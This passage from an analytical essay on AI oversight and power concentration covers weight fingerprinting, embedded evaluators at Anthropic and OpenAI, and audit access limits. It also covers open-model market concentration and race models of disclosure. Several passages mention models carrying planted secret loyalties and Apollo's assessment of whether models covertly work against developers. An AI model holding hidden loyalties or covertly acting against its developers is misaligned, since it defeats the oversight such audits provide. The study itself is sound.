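She can take a fingerprint of the weights with a *cryptographic hash function*, a procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters. A common one, SHA-256, produces 64 characters however large the file is. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint. A year later, an inspector can take the fingerprint of the weights in a robot and compare it with hers.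 The army can let her publish the fingerprint, since nobody can work out the weights from it.

When a company keeps its weights on its own servers, customers can't take the fingerprint themselves. They need an inspector with access to the servers, or special chips that report what they are running in a way the company can't forge.

A matching fingerprint shows only that the model's weights haven't changed since the audit. If the auditor missed a secret loyalty, the model still has it. When somebody changed Grok's system prompt in May 2025, the weights could have stayed the same, and a fingerprint of the weights wouldn't detect such a change. Inspectors would also need fingerprints of the instructions and the surrounding software.

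In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, a fingerprint could have shown whether the company had altered Claude after delivering it. It would not have addressed the D.C. Circuit's other concern, which was what Anthropic had trained into Claude before delivery.

### The evaluators Anthropic let in

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to bring in *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work inside the company. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide, Anthropic said the evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, which would let them observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and uses its models. OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly promised the same.

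The two companies then had to decide what the evaluators could publish. Amodei had said the evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control". But according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication in early October because they feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and decided what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it would redact confidential information but did not want to approve whole reports.

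Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. It had not yet decided what the evaluators could see or how they would report. Anthropic pays for the work, and it has run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. That seems right, because an evaluator that is too critical could lose that business as well as its evaluation fees. Anthropic has also discussed trial projects with non-profits that would cover their own costs.

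A separate project by METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities and dangers of AI, better shows what outsiders can achieve at Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks there from August to October 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw test results for unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees, but did not have unrestricted access to those models or to the company's systems. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Outsiders could hardly have learned this without such access, and it bears directly on whether a small lead in AI can grow into a large one.

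Outsiders still can't check METR's findings. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to go faster. That reason is serious, but it will apply to almost any evidence about why one company is ahead. METR had the right to tell readers about the redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

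METR has also contradicted Anthropic in public. In February 2026 the company published a report arguing that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report using unpublished material and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers a later report, METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Evaluators who depend on a company for access can evidently still embarrass it, though the company can decline to invite them back.

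### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns by trial and error. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Depending on the project, the assessors can see unreleased models, source code and training data.

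This access is deep by past standards, but it is less than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that nobody can read OpenAI's internal chat and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

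*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out Apollo's terms. A team of six will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

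Employees who want to report a superior have a harder time. OpenAI keeps a list of employees who may talk to Apollo. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, although it can ask for more people to be added to the list. The rule protects trade secrets, but it also means OpenAI would learn who was about to complain. OpenAI had already dismissed three employees in October for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

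*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is sensible for a security flaw, which criminals could exploit as soon as they read about it, but it would be a bad rule for evidence against an executive, who could use the time to destroy records or fire witnesses.

The assessments have a more basic limit as a safeguard against the abuse of power. Apollo's task is to assess whether a model works against its developers' intentions. If the chief executive had ordered that a model be secretly loyal to him, the model would be doing what its developer intended. Apollo might still discover the loyalty, since it will see training data and records of what models do inside the company. But none of the four is responsible for finding out who at OpenAI uses its best models and for what purpose.

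### Checks that depend on the company's consent

Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's announcement omitted Altman's September pledge and cited a weaker promise. On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed an accord at the White House that commits them to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. NPR reports that the accord is voluntary. Unlike the yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028, it lets a company choose a friendly auditor, ask a narrow question and say that it has kept its word. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms that would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a body to oversee the auditors.

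Voluntary access can end quickly, as Britain's experience shows. The UK AI Security Institute had tested Anthropic's earlier models, including Mythos Preview. But Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving the institute access first, though it gave access to similar American organisations, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. No developer had previously kept a major model from the institute before launch. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that Anthropic had not explained the decision, and that British officials feared American companies were turning protectionist.

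Only approved partners could use Mythos 5.1, which made the missing test less dangerous for the public but also meant that almost nobody else in Britain could examine the model. The institute had no legal right to insist on examining it. Mondaq reports that a parliamentary committee called in September for a new law to put the institute on a statutory footing, but a British law might do little about a model that its American developer chose not to sell in Britain.

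### Checks between states

A government worried about a rival's AI project can learn some things about it without anyone's consent. Satellites can spot a large data centre by its size, cooling equipment and power supply. Few companies make advanced chips, so sales records give a rough idea of how many a country has. Neither satellite images nor sales records show what the chips are used for, so the inspections that Hendrycks and colleagues want would need to cover that.

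*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to verify limits on large training runs. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights it was working on, and the developer would keep a record of how it had trained each model. Inspectors could then repeat small parts of the training and check whether the results matched the stored fingerprints. If a chip held fingerprints that matched no declared training run, the developer would have to explain them. In an agreement between two governments, both would need to trust the chips, and inspectors would still have to find undeclared chips.

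This could show how much computing power a country had put into training, but not whether its researchers had discovered a method that needed much less, or what the government planned to do with the finished model. Arms control is easier in this respect. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors could count the warheads on a missile, which was what mattered, while covers hid their design. To learn what a model can do, inspectors have to run it, and few governments would let a rival do that with their best military AI.

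Secrecy also keeps out a country's own citizens. Independent researchers can't repeat tests on a classified model, and journalists can't ask its users what they do with it. Even the developer may not know how it is used. Anthropic can't read the prompts that the Pentagon gives its copy of Claude, so an evaluator embedded at Anthropic couldn't tell whether the military was using it to watch Americans. Only someone the government lets in could find out, such as the department's inspector general or the legislators on the committees that oversee it. The president can dismiss the inspector general but not the legislators.

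## Whether releasing models and data spreads power

Auditors and inspectors can examine a closed model only as long as a company or government lets them. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights needs no permission and keeps the model whatever happens to its developer. The main argument for treating open release as a safeguard is that if anyone can run a strong model, nobody can monopolise it or cut others off from it. Hugging Face benefited from this in the summer of 2026, when closed models refused to help it fight off OpenAI's agents and it used the open model GLM instead.

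Releasing a model most clearly spreads the ability to use it. Suppose a local newspaper runs an open-weight model on rented chips to search thousands of leaked council documents. It has gained a tool that the council can't take away. But most of what customers spend on AI may still go to the makers of closed models. The newspaper also couldn't build the next version of its model, so it depends on a developer continuing to give models away. And the council can run the same model to find out who leaked the documents. Use, revenue, the ability to build frontier models and political power can therefore spread separately, and a study that measures one may reveal little about the others.

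### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (HHI). They square each company's percentage share of the market and add up the results. If three companies have 50%, 30% and 20%, the HHI is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. If five companies have 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%, it is 900 + 625 + 400 + 225 + 100 = 2,250. A monopoly scores 10,000. Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated, so both of these example markets qualify.

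The *Gini coefficient* measures inequality among all participants. It runs from 0, when everyone has the same share, to 1, when one participant has everything. Five companies with 20% each have a Gini of 0 and an HHI of 2,000. If thousands of hobbyists then publish models that hardly anyone uses, the HHI barely changes but the Gini rises almost to 1.

Both numbers depend on which market the shares are measured in. If the five unequal companies all rented their chips from one supplier, the HHI would be 2,250 for AI services and 10,000 for chips.

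### Downloads from Hugging Face

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, applied both measures to Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open-weight models, using its records of 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. To get closer to real use, they counted at most one download per user per day and ignored models with fewer than 200 downloads. In their main comparisons, they also counted only downloads from a model's first year, because old software keeps fetching old models automatically.

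The market started out highly concentrated. Until late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40–60% of downloads, and American developers had more than 60%. In 2021 the HHI was around 3,000 for developers and 6,000 for countries. (The paper's wording could suggest the reverse, but three leading companies that share at most 60% of a market can't push its HHI above 3,600.)

Concentration then fell sharply. In August 2022 the start-up Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image generator that people could adapt at home, and thousands of hobbyists began publishing their own variants. Companies' share of downloads dropped from 69% in the years up to 2022 to 37% in 2025, while the share of individual users rose from 17% to 39%. Google, Meta and OpenAI ended up with a marginal share. Longpre and colleagues found that concentration fell whether they compared models, developers or countries.

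In 2025 it began to rise again, and this time Chinese companies gained. Among models published between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and American developers 15.8%. DeepSeek and Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, together accounted for 14%. More than half of the downloads were of models from individuals and online groups without a listed country, so neither nation dominated. Longpre and colleagues suspect a cycle in which a new technology lets newcomers in and its leaders then consolidate their position. They may be right, but five years of data contain only one such cycle.

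A new kind of middleman also appeared, which mostly shrinks or converts other people's models to make them easier to run. Three such groups had over 22% of recent downloads. The largest, lmstudio-community, had 16.4%, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek's own account. These groups influence which models ordinary users can run conveniently, but they depend on others to train the models.

Meanwhile, users learned less about the models they downloaded. In 2022, 79.3% of downloads were of models whose developers had disclosed their training data and made it available. By 2025 this had fallen to 39%, and for the first time models with undisclosed data were downloaded more than models that met the stricter definition of open source. These figures come from a sample of 2,875 of the most popular models, which account for about half of all downloads. Some of the fall may reflect changes in which models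 people wanted, since the small text models of 2021 date from when researchers routinely named their datasets.

Downloads are a weak measure of power. The data excludes closed models, so if every business switched from Qwen to Claude, Hugging Face's HHI wouldn't show that power had become more concentrated. A hosting company may download a model once and serve it to a million customers, while a hobbyist may download ten models and never open them. One of the two most downloaded models, adetailer, finds faces and hands in AI-generated pictures so that another program can touch them up. The median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million weights, while Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion, according to TechInformed, about 7,000 times as many. Longpre and colleagues recommend using their figures to identify broad trends rather than to measure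 concentration precisely.

### What people use and what they pay for

Open and closed models can be compared directly on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one account. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) studied OpenRouter's prices and traffic from May to September 2025. It measured traffic in *tokens*, the roughly word-length pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

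Open models cost an average of $0.23 per million tokens, compared with $1.86 for closed models. Competition explains much of the difference. Anyone with enough chips can host an open-weight model. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. The open models scored about 90% as high as the closed models on a set of graduate-level science questions, and did about as well or better on most other tests.

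Yet open models handled only about 21% of the tokens and brought in about 4% of the revenue. In one week of September 2025, customers spent $2.7 million on Anthropic's models and $76,000 on DeepSeek's. Even the revenue figures for open models overstate what their developers earned, because customers who used a copy of DeepSeek hosted by another company paid that company. The HHI, calculated from the revenues that Nagle and Yue give for the largest developers that week, is about 4,400, which is higher than in the example with three companies.

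Many customers chose a closed model when an open one was both cheaper and better on the tests. An open version of Qwen, a Chinese model, beat GPT-4.1 on science questions (75% to 67%) and on programming (52% to 46%) at about a tenth of the price, but GPT-4.1 got far more use. Nagle and Yue estimate that customers worldwide could have saved about $25 billion in 2025 by switching in such cases. The estimate assumes that only price and test scores matter, which they admit is false. Customers may also care about reliability, find switching a nuisance or distrust Chinese models. The study can't show which of these reasons matters most.

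Nagle and Yue also simulated the opposite change, in which open models disappeared and their users moved to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. Total spending would have risen by only 1–3.5%, because closed developers also sell cheap models. But this may understate how much open models help keep AI affordable, because the simulation holds the prices of closed models fixed, and the companies that sell them might charge more if customers had nowhere else to go. Nagle and Yue think open models probably do restrain those prices, though they did not test it.

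In spring 2026, whoisnnamdi's *Tokens Aren't Fungible* still put the open-model share of OpenRouter's tokens at a stable 30% or so. On 2 June, the investor Tunguz (2026) reported that open-weight models had reached 69.1% in the latest week. Sacra's *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth* attributes more than half of the platform's usage to Chinese open models alone. Demand for open models jumps when developers launch new ones, as Tunguz points out, so a single week may exaggerate the change.

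Even with 69.1% of the tokens, open models would have collected only about 22% of that week's revenue at 2025 average prices (0.691 × $0.23 ≈ $0.16 for open models, and 0.309 × $1.86 ≈ $0.57 for other models). Prices have changed since, so this is only a rough estimate.

OpenRouter's customers also probably use more open models than other customers do, because they joined a service whose main attraction is easy switching. Lisk (2026), who also studied competition on the platform, limits the conclusions to that market for this reason. The data leave out people who run models on their own machines and companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, as large ones often do. Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market in 2025. Longpre and colleagues considered using its figures but decided that Hugging Face downloads were more reliable, partly because OpenRouter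 attracts extra traffic for models that customers can't get elsewhere.

### How far open models lag behind

Open release can weaken a monopoly on the best AI only if the open models are good enough. Nagle and Yue measured how long it took an open model to match each new best score by a closed one. On science questions, the average time fell from 27 weeks in the first half of 2024 to 13 weeks in the first half of 2025.

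Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lag behind the best models on its capability index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, slightly more than the three months it had found for 2023 to October 2025. Under a stricter rule, requiring the open model to score higher than the older closed one, the gap was six months. The difference on the index was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

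Researchers measure hacking ability separately because a lead there may be especially useful to an attacker. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two Chinese open-weight models with older closed ones on short tasks and the simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its hacking index, six to seven months behind.

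| Measured by | Skill | Period | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagle and Yue | Science questions | First half of 2025 | 13 weeks |
| Epoch AI | General capability | January–May 2026 | 4 months (6 under the stricter rule) |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | Mid-2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attack | Mid-2026 | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

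The AISI rows refer to GLM-5.2, the better of the two models it tested. Because the methods differ, the table can't show whether the lag grew between 2025 and 2026. Epoch AI found a slightly larger gap than before, and AISI found a smaller one.

At the doubling rate assumed earlier, a lag of four to six and a half months means that the best closed model can handle tasks two to three times as long as the best open one. An open model is clearly much better than nothing, but it could still fall short of an important threshold that the closed one has passed. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will soon repeat the big jump in hacking skill that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. When AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 in July, they found it performed "significantly below" the newest frontier models (UK AISI / CAISI (2026)).

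Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimate of the gap between open and closed models may be too small. Open models tend to do worse on tests their developers couldn't see in advance, perhaps because the developers tune them for the public ones. And developers of closed models don't always release their best ones. An executive who keeps an exceptional model inside the company could therefore have a larger lead than any of these figures, and publishing other companies' models would not remove that lead.

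### The case that openness leaves power where it is

Two groups of researchers have explained why open models may not erode the leading companies' position, even if the models are cheap and only months behind.

In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) look at everything that goes into an AI system, including data, labour, software tools and computing power. They accept that an open model lets outsiders inspect it, reuse it and build on it. But training a comparable model still requires the other ingredients, and a few large companies control most of them. Openness can even strengthen those companies, because when thousands of outsiders learn to use and improve a company's free software, the company gets better tools and a supply of engineers who already know them.

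They also complain that companies use the word "open" loosely. *Open (For Business)* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, describes the term as often closer to marketing than to a technical description. A company that releases weights without data can present itself as an opponent of monopoly and ask legislators for lighter rules, while withholding the information others would need to rebuild the model.

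*Old Moats for New Models* (2024), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Krieger and Abhishek Nagaraj, applies an idea from the economics of innovation to AI. An inventor whose idea is easy to copy may earn little from it, while the profit goes to whoever owns the *complementary assets*, the other things needed to turn the idea into a business. If anyone can copy a new soft drink, a company that already has bottling plants and supermarket contracts will probably sell the most of it. In AI, the complementary assets include chips, data centres and existing customers. Azoulay and colleagues expect control of these assets to produce a concentrated market in which newcomers play subordinate roles. They suggest that the best hope for open AI may be a "rogue" technology giant that gives models away to hurt its rivals.

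### Testing the argument on revenue and chips

The revenue figures for 2026 fit this argument, since open release did not stop Anthropic, a closed developer, from growing very fast. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, consider the open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the programming and other tasks that brought Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. Even so, Anthropic took in more than three times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as in the whole of 2025. Open models may yet cut into that revenue, since both were only a few months old and large customers switch slowly.

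Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, attributes the difference between closed and open developers to the kind of work each sells. Closed developers earn money from the most valuable professional work, where a slightly better model may be worth a much higher price. A law firm that pays a lawyer hundreds of dollars an hour doesn't care much whether a million tokens cost $2 or 20 cents. Lambert expects the market for open models to take far longer to develop, though he also thinks people exaggerate how unbeatable closed laboratories will become by using AI to improve AI.

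Chip ownership became more concentrated while open models improved. By the end of 2025, five American companies had raised their share of the world's AI computing power to 71%. Some companies that host open models rent chips from these five, so wider use of open models can bring the five more business.

However, Epoch AI's estimates suggest that followers need far less computing power than leaders to train their models. Training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in January 2026, took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, compared with 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on the capability index less than six months later, with about a tenth of the computing power. Epoch AI labels the GPT-5 figure speculative, but even if it is several times too high, Kimi K2.5 used less. This is evidence against a strong version of Azoulay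 and colleagues' argument, that newcomers can't get near the frontier without a tech giant's data centres.

Published research probably helped Moonshot. Its report on an earlier model, Kimi K2, describes a design similar to that of DeepSeek-V3, and DeepSeek had published that model's weights and a detailed technical paper. Openness therefore seems to have spread some of the ability to build strong models, at least to other companies with hundreds of skilled engineers and a lot of money.

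Closed developers may also have helped unwillingly, through *distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, according to The Decoder. The accusation comes from an official of a rival country and isn't proof. If it's true, part of what looks like a benefit of openness came from paid access to a closed model, and a follower that needs the leader's answers can hardly overtake the leader. The leader could also slow the follower down by selling access to fewer customers or by keeping its best model to itself.

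Meta long differed from other large AI companies by giving away its Llama models. But in April 2026 it offered its new model, Muse Spark, only through a connection that it controls. Alibaba publishes many Qwen models but keeps some of the strongest ones closed. Both companies can decide with each new model whether openness still suits them. If the leading Chinese developers also kept their new models closed, open models would immediately start to fall further behind.

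None of this evidence shows what would have happened without open release, and revenue and chips might have been even more concentrated. Nagle and Yue stress that their statistical comparisons don't identify causes, and Longpre and colleagues describe trends without explaining them. There seems to be no causal study of whether open release makes the AI industry less concentrated. A researcher could look for an effect on prices by comparing what closed models charge for programming and for, say, translation after the sudden release of an open model that is good at the first but poor at the second. If openness restrains prices, those for programming should fall more.

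### Who can still cut off an open model's users

The most convincing benefit of open release is protection against being cut off. AISI, which otherwise worries about open weights, notes that they give users a dependable base that no provider can change or withdraw. A government needs to pressure only one company to stop someone from using a closed model, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic in June 2026. It would have to reach 16 hosting companies and everyone who had already saved a copy to stop the same person from using DeepSeek-V3.

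But few people can run the strongest open models themselves. If each of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights takes up half a byte, a common degree of compression, the model needs 1.4 terabytes of memory. Holding it would take more than 40 graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each. A university or a medium-sized company could afford such a system, but those who can't have to rent one. Smaller models need less memory, and Epoch AI found in 2025 that models that fit on home hardware matched the performance of frontier models within a year of their release.

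The developer can also keep some control through the licence. TechInformed reports that anyone may use, modify and share Kimi K3, but certain businesses that host it for others need a separate agreement with Moonshot. Since most users rely on hosts, Moonshot could make the model harder to get, at least in countries whose courts would enforce the licence. It has no such control over a company that runs the model only for its own use.

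Open-weight models make a government in Europe or Africa more independent. If an American company or the White House cut it off from Claude, its ministries could switch to an open-weight model a few months behind. They would depend on a Chinese developer for improvements, but could keep using the model they already had. Open release has probably shifted some power from American companies to Chinese ones, and some from both to their customers.

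It's much harder to say whether citizens have gained power over their own governments. The local newspaper can search its leaked documents, and a small opposition party can analyse a budget it didn't have the staff to read. But the interior ministry can use the same model to read everyone's messages, without a supplier that might object as Anthropic did to the Pentagon. The ministry also has more computers, more data about citizens, and police officers to act on the results. A tool that everyone can use may therefore help the stronger side more. Download and token counts can't settle this, because they don't show who used a model against whom, and no study seems to have measured the effect of open models on political power.

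### What releasing the training data does

Training data has different uses from a finished model. Publishing it can save a newcomer the work of collecting and cleaning data, and lets researchers check what went into a model.

LAION-5B and Stable Diffusion are the best example of releasing both data and a model. LAION-5B is a collection of links to almost six billion captioned images that a German non-profit published in March 2022. Stable Diffusion's makers trained the model largely on parts of this collection and released it five months later. Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, put the cost of the computing at about $600,000. A start-up could raise that much, so the free data made a real difference, and it led to the thousands of Stable Diffusion variants on Hugging Face.

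In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION's image dataset contained links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew it and later published a cleaned version. Outsiders could discover this only because the links were public. A closed image generator might have been trained on similar images without anyone outside the company finding out.

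Free data makes less difference at the frontier, because a newcomer who saves money on collecting text still has to pay for the chips. Established companies can use the data too. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, supplied 60% of GPT-3's training mixture, according to OpenAI, which then kept the model closed. Sutskever described the same problem with publishing science, which is that people with the most hardware gain the most from it.

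The developers of the strongest open-weight models have not published their training data, which is consistent with their low scores on the transparency index. By contrast, the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, publishes the data and code behind its Olmo models. Researchers can use these to study, for example, whether a model is reasoning or repeating text from its training data. But the largest model in the Olmo 3 family, from 2025, has 32 billion weights, about a ninetieth as many as Kimi K3. So far, full openness has helped researchers study AI more than it has helped anyone challenge the leading AI companies.

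That judgement rests on a few examples. There seems to be no causal study of whether open training data has helped new companies enter the market. LAION's withdrawal is a poor natural experiment because copies were already in circulation and companies with money could collect images themselves.

There is better evidence that training data helps auditors. The successful teams in Marks and colleagues' experiment had access to it, and searching training data exposed planted loyalties in Lamerton and Roger's tests. But a company could show auditors its data in confidence, which would help competitors much less than publishing it and would not expose any private information in it. Publication adds the chance that someone nobody thought of hiring will look through the data, as the researchers at Stanford did.

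## When disclosure increases the danger

The public links that let Stanford researchers find the abusive images in LAION's collection would have let anyone else find them too. Developers also can't choose who uses what they publish. A rival that sees a company's test results may conclude that it needs to hurry, and an army may download a model that the developer would never have sold to it. Complying with disclosure rules can also cost a small company more than it can afford, which helps its larger competitors.

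### A race to build the first powerful AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to study how knowledge of one another's abilities affects teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *x*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *x* − *s* wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. The model covers accidents rather than abuses of power, but a developer in a hurry may also skip the checks that would catch a secret loyalty or misuse by an executive.

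A team's own success is worth 1 to it, and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity, so a team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins and a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If μ is 1, the weakest possible team can draw level with a fully cautious team of the greatest possible capability by dropping all its precautions. If μ is 3, dropping them closes only a third of the gap.

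Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All *n* teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to the team and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and its AI is now more likely to fail by ε, so it loses ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the loss, which gives

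s = μ / (n × e)

or complete safety (*s* = 1) if the fraction is greater than 1. With two teams and μ = *e* = 1, each chooses *s* = 1/2, and the risk of disaster is 1/2.

Now suppose that every team knows every capability, and that the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the challenger must go below *s* − Δ to win, so winning is worth at most *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The challenger gives up as long as *s* − Δ is no greater than *s*(1 − *e*), so the highest safety the leader can afford is

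s = Δ / e

again with a maximum of 1. A leader with a small margin has to take large risks to keep it. With two teams and μ = *e* = 1, the margin averages 1/3, so the expected risk is 2/3. The general formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give the same results, 1/2 without information and 2/3 with it.

However, this comparison is a poor guide to disclosure, because a company that tests its models already knows a good deal about its own capability but lacks knowledge of its rivals. Armstrong and colleagues also work out this case, in which a team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/(*ne* − *e* + 1), or *x*/2 in the example. The more capable team wins. Its capability averages 2/3, so its safety averages 1/3 and the risk is 2/3. The whole increase in risk therefore comes from teams learning their own capability, and disclosing it to rivals adds no further risk.

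Other values give different answers. These are the risks of disaster for two teams, calculated from the same formulas:

| Importance of capability (μ) | Enmity (e) | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0% | 8% | 16% |

When μ is 3, disclosure to rivals doubles the risk. Teams that know only their own capability take large risks if they are weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. If teams know each other's capabilities, they take large risks whenever they are closely matched, even if both are strong. But when μ is 1 and enmity is 0.5, disclosure lowers the risk, because a team that can see it is well ahead no longer has to take risks to win.

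### When a small lead doesn't settle the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. If one state's score is ahead by *d*, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

where exp is the exponential function and *m* measures how decisive a lead is. When *m* is 0, the race is a coin toss. When *m* is 6, a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time, and when *m* is 60, it wins more than 99% of the time.

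Luck makes it safer for rivals to know each other's capabilities. Two closely matched states have little reason to give up some safety if they know it will barely improve their chances. In an example with μ = 1.44 and *e* = 0.9, public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* was above about 6. Disclosure needn't be much more dangerous even in a completely decisive race. With the same μ and *e*, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of about 49% whether capabilities are public or private.

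Emery-Xu and colleagues find examples of both effects in the Cold War. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and showed the Americans that a rival was slightly ahead. President Eisenhower, who had given the American satellite programme a low priority, then sped it up. Secrecy did more harm in the race to build intercontinental missiles. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning them out "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The Americans responded by building missiles quickly. In 1961, when they had 40, they learned that the Soviet Union had 4.

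Accurate figures might have prevented some of that rush. But the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so most of the build-up came after it had accurate figures. A few cases chosen to illustrate a theory can't test it. This one suggests that states also race for reasons that better information doesn't remove.

For AI, much depends on how decisive developers believe a lead to be. The frequent changes in who leads suggest that no lead has been decisive yet, but a developer who expects the next one to be final will still behave as if *m* were very high. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states are more likely to expect a decisive lead when they expect rapid progress. When AI is improving fastest, overseers most need to know what it can do, but rivals are also most likely to respond to that information by cutting corners. News such as METR's finding that Anthropic was improving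 its models about twice as fast as before could prompt them to do so.

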